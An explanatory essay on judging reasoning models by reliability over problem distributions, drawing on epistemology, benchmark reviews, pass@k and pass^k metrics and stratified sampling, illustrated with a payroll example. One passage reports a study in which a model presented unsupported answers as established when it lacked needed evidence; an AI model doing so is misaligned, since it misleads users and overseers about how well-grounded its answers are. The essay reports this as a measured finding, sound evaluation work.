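# Evaluating Reasoning Models by Their Reliability Across Problem Distributions

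## What a reliability claim says that a correct answer does not

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it gives an answer. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) uses a broader definition of "large reasoning model" that covers any system that allocates or supervises several steps of computation beyond direct generation, including sampled search and tool use. Evaluators compare reasoning models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The usual score is the share of problems the model answers correctly.

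*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81% used exact matching at least in part, while only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reader of a typical score therefore learns how many final answers were right, but seldom how much the score would change if someone reran the test or wrote new problems of the same kind.

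Reliability is how dependably a model succeeds over a stated range of problems and a stated number of runs, where a run is one attempt at one problem. A hypothetical payroll office shows how this differs from giving a correct answer. The office pays $20 an hour, and one and a half times that for every hour beyond 40 in a week. Supervisors record each day's hours in informal notes, and a reasoning model reads the notes and calculates the week's pay. For an employee who works 10, 9, 9, 9 and 9 hours, the model answers $980, which is the correct pay for 40 regular hours and six overtime hours.

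The model may have applied the firm's rule, or it may have paid overtime for every hour beyond eight in a day. Under this daily rule, the overtime is 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 hours, which also adds up to six, so the pay is again $980. The two rules give different pay on a week of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours. The total is 40, so the firm owes no overtime and the right pay is $800, but the daily rule gives $860. In a five-day week, the rules disagree exactly when an employee works more than eight hours on one day and fewer than eight on another. We call such weeks mixed and all others steady. A correct answer on a steady week is no evidence about which of the two rules the model used.

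### Single processes and types of process

Philosophers have long studied the problem of beliefs that are true but formed in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* traces one answer to a 1931 note in which F. P. Ramsey described knowledge as belief that is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) developed the idea into a theory of justification, now called process reliabilism. On this theory, whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, which is roughly the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman reached this view by considering processes that produce error much of the time, such as guesswork, wishful thinking, hasty generalization and confused reasoning.

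In an example of Goldman's, Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. His belief could not have been false, since the truth is a necessary one, but he is still not justified in holding it. In a more everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an expert and a novice bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert matches what he sees against what he remembers, while the novice jumps to a conclusion out of excitement. They would get the same score if they were tested on that bird alone.

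Unlike a correct answer, a reliability claim is about a type of process. Philosophers distinguish a type, which is a repeatable way of getting from inputs to outputs, from a token, which is one occurrence of it, such as the model's reading of one set of notes on one afternoon. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, writes that a token happens once, the belief it yields is true or false, "and there's an end to it." Goldman observes that only types have statistical properties, such as producing truth 80% of the time.

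Alston also distinguishes reliability from a track record. A thermometer fresh off the assembly line may be perfectly reliable though nobody has used it yet. Its reliability is a disposition, which depends on what would happen over a suitable range of cases, and counting successes is the most direct way to find out about it. Goldman had left open whether "tendency" meant actual long-run frequency or something like a disposition, and Alston could not see how anyone might take it to mean actual frequency. Evaluators have good reason to side with Alston, since they mostly care about problems that no one has yet put to the model. Alston adds that a suitable range must contain enough cases and enough variety. Someone testing arithmetical ability, for example, would not use only very easy or only very hard problems.

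Evaluators can borrow this idea without adopting most of Goldman's theory. Critics have argued that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for justified belief; a standard counterexample is a clairvoyant whose faculty never errs but who has no reason to think he has it. Evaluators can set aside this dispute about justification because they apply reliability only to answers, and they need not decide whether a model believes anything. The type of process that matters here is an inference pattern, a repeatable way of getting from a kind of problem to an answer, such as adding up the week's hours and paying extra for those beyond 40. Any single run belongs to many types, which philosophers call the generality problem. Evaluators face this problem when they decide which problems a claim covers.

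Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, shows that a system's reliability depends heavily on the range of inputs over which it is measured. Buijsman considers a user who believes whatever an AI system outputs. One example is an image classifier that recognized vehicles perfectly in their typical positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong once researchers rotated them. One could defend almost any number as that classifier's reliability, depending on which poses are counted. Buijsman concludes that users can still form justified beliefs from such systems, provided that the inputs stay within the narrower range where the system does well.

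### Two levels of chance

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) expresses these ideas as a simple probability model with two draws, one of a problem and one of a run.

The first draw picks a problem, x, from a problem distribution, which is a set of possible problems with a weight for each. For the payroll office, the set contains every week's notes the firm might receive, and the weights reflect how often each kind arrives. The model then attempts x and succeeds with probability p(x). This probability depends on the model and its setup as well as the problem, so another model, or the same model with a different prompt, may have a different p(x). For a given problem, model and setup, p(x) is fixed but unknown, and it stays the same even if another run gives a different outcome.

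The chance of success on a randomly drawn problem is then the weighted average of the success probabilities:

probability of success = Σ weight(x) × p(x)

Suppose 80% of the firm's weeks are steady and 20% are mixed. The model succeeds with probability 0.95 on every steady week, since it occasionally misreads a note or makes an arithmetic error. It succeeds with probability 0.5 on every mixed week, because it often falls back on the daily rule. Its overall probability of success is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

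A model's average success rate depends on how often each task comes up as well as on the model. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, an agent succeeds at one task with probability 0.2 and at another with probability 0.8. If the harder task comes up three-quarters of the time, the agent's average is 0.35. If the easier task comes up three-quarters of the time instead, the same agent averages 0.65.

Averages also conceal how failures are spread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analyzed 22 language models and, in *New Report*, describes two groups of problems on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One group was word problems about small tables of data, and the other was arguments to classify as valid or invalid. Compared with their results on the arguments, the models' results on the table problems were more consistent across runs of the same question but varied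 more between questions. Rerunning a failed question is therefore more likely to give a correct answer on the arguments than on the table problems, despite the similar averages.

Three measures bring out different parts of this picture:

- pass@1 is the average share of single runs that succeed.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on the same problem succeeds, averaged over problems.
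- pass^k is the probability that all k runs on the same problem succeed, averaged over problems. Milletarì and Kundu credit it to Yao and colleagues, who wanted a measure of how reliably agents repeat a success.

With three independent runs on each week's notes, the payroll figures come out as follows.

| Kind of week | Weight | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% | 95% | over 99.9% | 85.7% |
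| Mixed | 20% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| All weeks | 100% | 86% | 97.5% | 71.1% |

The same model looks nearly flawless or rather shaky, depending on which column you read. Pass^3 covers three readings of one employee's notes. The chance that the model gets three different, randomly drawn weeks right is 0.86³, or about 64%.

Repeated runs are good at ruling out luck. On a question with five choices, a random guesser is right one time in five, but *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) puts the chance of ten right answers in ten runs at 0.0000001. However, repeated runs can't rule out a wrong rule that happens to give the right answer. A model that always applied the daily rule correctly would answer $980 for the 46-hour week in every run, and so would a model that had memorized the answer. To detect either problem, the evaluator has to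 change the question.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) withheld a value that the model needed and completed each visible prompt in two hidden ways, so that the same unsupported answer would be right in one version and wrong in the other. In 21 of 64 cases where the model needed more evidence, it presented an unsupported answer as established. Eleven of these answers were right by accident and ten were wrong. The nearly even split comes from the design, so it doesn't show how often unsupported answers turn out to be right elsewhere. But an ordinary accuracy score would have credited the model with eleven answers for which it had no grounds.

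### What a score of 95% can mean

Suppose the payroll firm now builds a benchmark. Someone at head office, where everyone works regular days, collects the notes for 100 past weeks, all of them steady. The model attempts each one once and gets 95 right.

On the narrowest reading, the 95% describes performance on these exact items. Even this claim requires a correct answer key and a fixed setup. One pass through the items is also a noisy measurement, and a second could easily give 93% or 97%, but more runs on the same 100 weeks would make the estimate as precise as needed. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that benchmark scores alone support only this narrow kind of claim, because at best they measure performance relative to one dataset and one learning problem. Any wider conclusion needs further assumptions and evidence for them.

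The firm wants to know about next year's weeks, so it needs a claim about the wider population of problems. NIST calls accuracy on the items in the test "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates the two by different methods. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of items adds uncertainty to the generalized estimate.

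Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that are together sufficient for generalizing from the test items to the population. The items must be independent of the model, which excludes any it saw in training. They must also be independent draws from the population in question, and there must be enough of them. The payroll benchmark does not meet the second condition. In the firm as a whole, a fifth of the weeks are mixed and the true figure is 86%, nine points below the score. More runs on the head-office weeks would not reveal this. Real benchmarks run the same risk. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on them would not predict performance on larger numbers. Wording can matter too. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), some models solved most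 of the probability problems, but their success was not fully stable when the researchers made superficial changes to the wording or planted a wrong suggestion in the prompt.

A still stronger reading is that the model has a sound inference pattern, in this case that it counts overtime by the week. Fair sampling alone will not establish this. Suppose only one week in a hundred is mixed at a branch office, and the firm samples that office's weeks fairly. The model succeeds there with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 94.6%. A model that always used the weekly rule and made the same slips would reach 95%. A random sample of 100 weeks would contain one mixed week on average, so the firm could hardly tell the two models apart. It would have to find weeks on which the rules disagree, and then check whether some other faulty rule might fit those weeks too.

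If the firm will only use the model at this branch, 94.6% is the figure that matters, whatever rule the model follows. But a manager who hears that the model "understands overtime" might give it the notes from a warehouse with irregular shifts, where most weeks are mixed and the success rate drops towards 50%. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) warns about this mistake, in which people interpret a word like "reasoning" as they would for a human and infer a range of related abilities that the test didn't measure. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) cautiously presents its scores as observed performance rather than underlying competence.

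### When one correct answer is enough

Sometimes a model's reliability doesn't matter. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one took months of repeated work under expert guidance, according to a *Quanta Magazine* account cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The theorem is proved regardless of how many of those attempts failed.

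The reason is that the check is complete. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. But Lean code can compile without errors and still state the wrong theorem, so a person must also compare the formal statement with the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, includes two lines of Lean that compile and look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement they define is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and the lines don't exclude it. No proof of that statement would compile.

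Buzzard asks whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in the checker. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answered all four questions within a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. A formal proof that assumes set theory also shows that two of those checkers will never accept an invalid argument. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 modules also found no errors.

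Such a check can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard ran out of memory while compiling an earlier proof of 13 million lines and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores. But checking a proof still takes far less work than finding one, and it requires no trust in the model. When answers can be checked this way, pass@k and the cost of the attempts are the useful figures. Success on one theorem doesn't show how often the same model would prove others.

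By contrast, if the payroll office pays 1,000 employees on the model's figures, about 140 of them will get the wrong amount, and nobody will know which ones. Someone could reread every note, but then the model would save the firm very little work. Princeton researchers who tested 14 models address this problem in a comment to NIST, where they call accuracy necessary but insufficient. They describe their findings as preliminary, though consistent with a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in use than on benchmarks.

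Many real cases fall in between, with a check that is quick but incomplete. The firm could flag any weekly pay above $2,000, which would catch a misplaced decimal point but miss an answer of $860 when the employee had earned $800. The firm would then need to estimate the share of all answers that are wrong but pass the check.

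## Deciding which problems the claim covers

The payroll model described earlier succeeded on 95% of head-office weeks, 86% of weeks across the whole firm, and a still lower percentage at a warehouse with irregular shifts. All of these figures are correct. A model's reliability is defined only for a specific set of problems and a weight for each one, and different choices can lead to very different figures.

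The choice is difficult because every problem a model solves belongs to many kinds at once. Suppose a recipe uses one cup of water for every two cups of flour, and a model correctly works out that six cups of flour need three cups of water. It has solved an arithmetic problem, a ratio problem, and a ratio problem with one cup of water. The model might get 96% of arithmetic problems right but only 85% of ratio problems, because it sometimes sets up the ratio the wrong way round. It might get 99% of ratio problems with one cup of water right, because they require so little calculation. The answer "three cups" doesn't determine which of these hypothetical figures is the reliability of the method that produced it.

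### The generality problem

This is the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman (1998) use against Goldman's process reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their main example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree, and believes there is a maple nearby. Her belief comes from vision, and more narrowly from recognizing a tree by its leaves. It also comes from judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually fails but works here because the obstruction is a pane of glass. Reliabilists have to say which of these types of process must be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified, and Conee and Feldman call the theory "radically incomplete" until they do.

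Reliabilists must also specify which situations count towards a type's reliability. For the sake of argument, Conee and Feldman accept Alston's proposal that a reliable type would yield mostly truths across a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter", but they remark in a note that it is unclear who "we" are. Evaluators must also specify whose typical situations count, since the head office and the warehouse typically encounter different kinds of weeks.

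Conee and Feldman set conditions for a solution, and two of them are good rules for evaluators. First, the choice of type must follow a general principle, because otherwise anyone can pick a convenient type for each case. They compare this to explaining that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then waiting for each result to find out which type was suitable. An evaluator makes the same mistake by running a test, noticing that the model did well on steady weeks, and then saying the claim covered only steady weeks. Second, reliabilists must describe the types without building in a judgment of the belief. A claim about "all problems within the model's competence" breaks this rule, because any problem the model failed would fall outside the claim.

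Conee and Feldman consider types drawn from common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Beddor's *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026) still counts the problem among the main challenges to reliabilism.

### What evaluators can borrow from the replies

Evaluators have an easier job than reliabilists because they are answering a particular user's question and can simply state the type. Reliabilists need a rule that finds the right type for any belief. Some replies to the generality problem are therefore good advice for evaluators even if they don't solve the problem for reliabilists.

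Mark Heller replies that context picks out the type. Conee and Feldman grant that this sometimes works. Suppose a man explains that he has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill and shifting into gear, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key. If he then jump-starts the car and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means. People who talk about knowledge hardly ever provide such a list, Conee and Feldman object, but an evaluator can write one.

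Other philosophers turn to psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a proposal by James Beebe, which starts from the broadest information-processing procedure behind the belief. Among the cases that use this procedure, Beebe looks for the broadest class that includes the case at hand and can't be divided into parts with different success rates. This is a sensible way to sort test problems. The earlier payroll model succeeded on 95% of steady weeks and 50% of mixed weeks, so the two belonged in separate groups. Dividing the notes by employees' surnames would presumably have produced groups with the same success rate.

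Julian Dutant and Erik Olsson object that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a single type or reduces reliability to truth. Evaluators can run into a similar difficulty if they keep dividing the problems after seeing the results. They end up with one problem in each group, and a model that attempted each problem once scores either 0% or 100% on every group.

Olsson replies that ordinary people already tend to agree on how to classify ways of forming beliefs. He draws on work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects strongly preferred words at a middle level of generality, such as "dog" over "animal" or "labrador". Benchmark makers use familiar labels too, but a label like "programming" can cover very different problems. Conee and Feldman make this complaint about common-sense types of belief formation in general. Their example is a hasty glance, which is enough to tell that there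 is a tree in the backyard but not how many leaves it has.

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items relevant to a use someone describes. When they changed the description from "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", the number of relevant items dropped sharply, so a programming score may mostly reflect performance in Python. Question format also mattered, since models that ranked at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could rank nearly last when asked to complete passages on the same subject.

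According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Wunderlich would judge a belief by a structured set of reliability figures from the many types it belongs to, rather than search for a single type. An evaluator can do a simple version of this by publishing the success rate for each kind of problem next to the average. Readers whose problems come in different proportions can then calculate their own average.

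Some philosophers answer that reliabilists aren't the only ones with this problem. Bishop argues that it affects every plausible theory of justification, and Comesaña makes a similar argument about any theory that requires beliefs to be based on evidence. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, disagrees, finding no parallel problem for evidentialism, the main rival theory. Whoever is right, an evaluator would still have to choose a range of problems.

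In a related but more useful example from Goldman, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots at the local gym, using roughly the same technique each time. Her friend Henry can tell that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to describe it in detail. Similarly, an evaluator can measure how often a model succeeds without knowing which inference pattern it uses. But Henry has only seen her play in the gym, so he would know much less about how well she shoots outdoors in a wind.

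### Four sets of weights for one model

Suppose the payroll office replaces its model with a newer one, model A, which always counts overtime by the week. Model A does equally well on steady and mixed weeks, so the office no longer needs to separate them. The office now sorts the notes into three new strata, groups of similar problems that it will sample and report separately.

In routine cases, the employee worked at one rate of pay all week. In unusual cases, the employee spent part of the week on a second job at a different rate. In rare cases, the notes correct the record of a week that the firm has already paid for, so the model has to work out the back pay. Routine cases make up 90% of use, and model A succeeds on each with probability 0.99. Unusual cases make up 9%, and it succeeds on each with probability 0.90. Rare cases make up 1%, and it succeeds on each with probability 0.40.

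If the firm weights each stratum by how often it comes up, model A scores

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.976

If it gives the three strata equal weight, the score is

(0.99 + 0.90 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.763

Both figures are correct. A manager who wants to know how many payslips will need correcting should use 0.976, which means about 24 errors in every 1,000. But this figure barely reflects the model's weakness on rare cases. If model A failed every one of them, its usage-weighted score would fall only to 0.972, while its equally weighted score would fall to 0.63. Equal weights are therefore better for finding out whether the model can handle every kind of case the firm deals with.

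An equally weighted score doesn't reflect how rarely some kinds of problem occur, and it depends on how the evaluator draws the boundaries between strata. If the firm split routine weeks into two strata, steady and mixed, there would be four strata in all and the score would rise to 0.82, even with the same model and notes.

A firm deciding whether to use model A at all also needs to know what its mistakes cost. Suppose an error costs $50 to fix in a routine or unusual case, but $1,000 in a rare one, where the firm has to reopen closed accounts. In 1,000 sets of notes, the model makes on average nine routine errors, nine unusual errors and six rare ones. The routine errors cost $450 in total, the unusual errors another $450, and the rare errors $6,000.

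To turn this into a score, the firm multiplies each stratum's share of use by the cost of an error there and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Model A then scores 0.884. The score is not the share of any set of payslips that the firm could count. It is also only as good as the cost estimates, and if a rare error cost $5,000 instead, it would be 0.689. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that benchmarks report the severity of failures and the worst outcomes as well as averages.

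The firm might also generate test notes with a program. Suppose the program has one setting for a second pay rate and another for a correction to a paid week, and switches each on half the time. Half the generated notes then involve back pay, a quarter involve only a second rate, and a quarter are routine. Model A scores 0.673 on this mixture. Generated tests take little work to produce and cover combinations that may be missing from last year's files, so they are good for finding which settings cause failures. However, back pay makes up half the test only because of how the programmer set up the options. If the program had picked one of the three strata at random, Model A would have scored 0.763.

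| Weighting | Routine | Unusual | Rare | Model A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.976 |
| Use and cost of failure | 75.6% | 7.6% | 16.8% | 0.884 |
| Equal weight per stratum | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.763 |
| Uniform over generator settings | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.673 |

The same weights can also affect which of two models looks better, a problem that comes up with overall scores.

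### Weights from actual use

Software engineers were weighting tests by use long before language models existed. John Musa, who helped found software reliability engineering, described its central tool, the operational profile, in *IEEE Software* in 1993. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (StickyMinds), he defines an operational profile as a complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities of occurrence. An operation is a major task, such as processing a fax call.

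Musa's example, adapted from a real AT&T project, is Fone Follower, a telephone service that forwards calls to wherever the subscriber is. The testers had 500 test cases to distribute among the service's operations. Processing a fax call accounted for 17% of use, so it got 85 test cases. Within each operation, Musa divides the possible inputs into classes that cause different processing, such as forwarding to a number in the local calling area, and chooses among the classes with equal probability. The profile also determines how often each operation comes up when the tests run, with adjustments for critical operations, where failure would be serious.

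Musa tells engineers who worry that they don't know how their product will be used that the figures usually exist somewhere on the business side of the company, or that they can derive them from an earlier release or a similar system. Otherwise, they can make a reasonable estimate, which he considers far better than having no profile. A payroll office could count last year's notes. This is harder for a general-purpose assistant, because its users can ask for anything and its logs leave out whatever people have learned not to ask it.

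An operational profile lists separate tasks, but some uses consist of many connected steps. For such cases, the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a model in which testers identify the states a system can be in during use and the probability of moving from each state to the next. They can then generate whole sessions, which would suit a payroll assistant that asks supervisors follow-up questions.

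If the weights are wrong, the prediction can be wrong even when the testing was careful. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, describes a large industrial system that engineers had tested according to an operational profile. The system's reliability in beta testing differed from what they expected, which they attributed to a difference in operational profile.

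Usage also changes after testing. In *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, Wohlin expects this as a system gains new services or its users change their behavior, and looks for a way to recertify the software without repeating every test. Separate results for each stratum make a simple version of this possible. If the payroll firm takes over a competitor and the firm's mix of notes becomes 80% routine, 15% unusual and 5% rare, model A's expected score falls from 0.976 to 0.947. The firm can calculate this without new runs, provided the competitor's notes are no harder than its own within each stratum.

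### How benchmark makers choose their problems

Most published benchmarks are not based on an operational profile. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that met their criteria. The review also recorded how the makers of the benchmarks selected the items.

In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues report that 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience samples, which consist of whatever items are easy to obtain, and that 17.1% used random or stratified sampling, where a stratified sample draws separately from each subgroup. The true share of convenience samples may be higher, because they write in the results that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience samples and "another 27.0%" did so in part, for a total of 39.3%. They also describe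 the 17.1% there as random sampling, without mentioning stratified samples. All these percentages are somewhat approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same paper often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

More than half of the benchmarks (55.2%) used targeted sampling at least in part, meaning their makers defined a space of tasks and deliberately picked items from it. Targeted sampling can ensure that a test includes rare kinds of problems, but it doesn't show how often those problems come up in use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

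Bean and colleagues use the AIME questions, with their easy numbers, as an example of what can go wrong with convenience samples. Generating more items doesn't automatically help. Nearly half of the benchmarks (47.5%) include synthetic examples to increase their size, and Bean and colleagues warn that benchmark makers should consider the risk of unrepresentative sampling there too.

They make eight recommendations:

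- define the phenomenon
- measure only that phenomenon
- build a representative set of items
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- compare models with statistical methods
- analyze the errors
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it should

In their checklist for the definition, they ask makers to specify its scope, acknowledge what it leaves out, and measure any sub-skills separately. They also argue that a small, well-designed set of items can support stronger conclusions than a larger one, at less cost. The sampling plan sets how many items each stratum needs.

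Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its makers attribute the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would mark how much of each skill every problem requires. They would also let models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to evaluate, so that arithmetic slips don't count as failures of reasoning. But the payroll office should count such slips, because an employee gets the wrong pay whether the error is in arithmetic or reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

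### What to write down before testing

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an operational envelope, which describes the conditions the claim covers. The envelope includes the intended users, the distribution of inputs, the tools and any expected attacks. The evidence applies to the exact configuration that the evaluators tested. Anyone who later changes the prompt, the model or a tool should record the change and retest whatever it affects.

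The payroll office can put its decisions on one page before it runs any tests:

- **Population.** All weekly notes that supervisors at any branch send to the payroll office in the coming year. The dates matter because success rates can change. The philosopher Matthew Frise makes this point about weather forecasts, which are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago.
- **Weights.** 90% routine, 9% unusual and 1% rare, based on a count of last year's notes. The firm will also publish the result for each stratum.
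- **Model setup.** The version of model A, the full prompt, the settings, any tools such as a calculator, and the number of attempts allowed. The firm also has to decide how to score a refusal. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success if the model recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person.
- **Excluded problems.** Notes in languages other than English, and kinds of notes that the firm has never received, which need tests of their own.

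The firm might also exclude rare cases and give them to a clerk. Model A's success rate on the remaining notes would be 0.972 / 0.99, or about 98.2%. The firm can legitimately claim this rate if the clerk removes the rare cases before they reach the model. If the clerk misses half of them, the success rate on the notes that reach the model is about 97.9%, and one in seven of its errors is expensive.

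With this exclusion, the firm can write its claim with a blank for the result: "In one attempt, with this prompt and these tools, model A calculates the correct pay for __% of next year's notes in English, weighted by last year's use and leaving out corrections to weeks already paid."

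## Drawing test problems and generating variants

The payroll firm can fill in the blank in its claim by testing model A on a sample of notes. Suppose it has decided to let the model handle the rare cases after all, so the claim covers routine, unusual and rare notes. The firm has last year's notes on file and can run the model on at most 1,000 of them, once each.

### Three ways to choose 1,000 notes

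Notes from the head office are the easiest to collect, but a convenience sample like this made an earlier model look nine points better than it was.

In a simple random sample, a computer picks the notes so that each has the same chance of being chosen. The sample's success rate will still differ from the full file's by chance, but the firm can calculate the typical size of that difference, which is called the standard error. With a true success rate of 0.976 and 1,000 notes, the standard error is √(0.976 × 0.024 / 1,000), or about 0.0048.

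Many benchmark makers instead select items by stated rules, a method called criterion sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 46.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed used it at least in part. If the firm kept only typed notes, its score would apply only to typed notes, and someone would have to argue separately that handwritten ones are no harder.

A simple random sample would contain ten rare cases on average, but about one sample in fifteen would contain five or fewer. Stratified sampling removes this variation. The firm sorts the notes into strata, then draws a random sample of a fixed size from each. If the sizes are proportional to actual use, it draws 900 routine notes, 90 unusual ones and 10 rare ones. The standard error of the overall score is then about 0.0044. For the rare cases alone it is 0.155, so the firm could easily observe a success rate of 30% or 50% on them when the model's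 true rate is 40%.

The firm could instead draw 400 routine, 300 unusual and 300 rare notes. Model A would get about 396, 270 and 120 of them right, or 78.6% of the sample. That percentage describes a mixture of notes that the firm will never receive. To get back to actual use, the firm multiplies each stratum's success rate by its weight:

estimated success rate = Σ weight × (successes in stratum / notes drawn from stratum)

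Here that gives 0.90 × 396/400 + 0.09 × 270/300 + 0.01 × 120/300 = 0.976. The standard error of the reweighted score is

√( Σ weight² × p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the success rate in a stratum and n is the number of notes drawn from it.

| Plan | Routine | Unusual | Rare | Standard error, all notes | Standard error, rare notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.0044 | 0.155 |
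| Rare kinds oversampled | 400 | 300 | 300 | 0.0047 | 0.028 |
| Smallest overall error | 740 | 220 | 40 | 0.0038 | 0.077 |

Oversampling makes the estimate for rare cases more than five times as precise and barely affects the overall score. This is worthwhile because an error on a rare case costs the firm $1,000. With only ten rare cases, the firm could hardly tell a model that succeeds on 40% of them from one that succeeds on 60%.

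The last row of the table shows the split that minimizes the overall standard error. It gives each stratum a number of notes proportional to weight × √(p(1 − p)). Even this plan includes four times as many rare cases as their share of use would give, because a stratum where the model almost always succeeds needs fewer notes per unit of weight than one where it succeeds about half the time. The firm would need a small pilot test to get rough values of p.

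A firm with 1,000 employees receives about 52,000 notes a year, so it has about 520 rare cases to draw from. A firm with 100 employees would have only about 52, so it would have to write about 250 more to test the model on 300.

### From one problem to a template

A template is a problem with blanks for names, numbers or conditions. Each problem generated from it is a variant, and the variants of one original form a family. Suppose the firm starts with a real note: "We put Dana down for 38 hours last week, but she worked 43. Please pay the difference." The firm owes her two hours at $20 and three at $30, or $130. The firm can turn the note into a template in four steps.

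1. Choose the blanks. The name, the recorded hours and the hours actually worked can all vary. The rates of pay stay fixed.
2. Set valid ranges. Both numbers of hours can be any whole number from 30 to 50, which gives 441 pairs.
3. Compute the answer by program. The program works out the week's pay for each number of hours and subtracts one from the other.
4. Reject impossible cases. If the employee didn't work more hours than the firm recorded, there is no back pay to calculate. This removes 231 pairs and leaves 210.

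The ranges determine which mistakes the template can expose. In 55 of the 210 pairs, neither number exceeds 40, so a model that applies the $20 rate to every missing hour gets the right answer. Another 55 pairs have no number below 40, so applying the $30 rate throughout also works. Only the other 100 pairs require both rates. If the firm had set the range at 30 to 40 hours, it would never have caught a model that ignores overtime.

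In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) followed much the same steps with 100 questions from the GSM8K test set. Many of their templates had a divisibility condition, since grade-school answers should be whole numbers. Automated checks confirmed that the original numbers satisfied each template's conditions and led to the original answer. They then read ten variants of every template and, after testing the models, reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

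*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RV-Bench, a benchmark whose templates are 230 short programs. Each program has three parts, which pick the numbers, compute the answer and write out the question. The benchmark uses each program to generate five variants.

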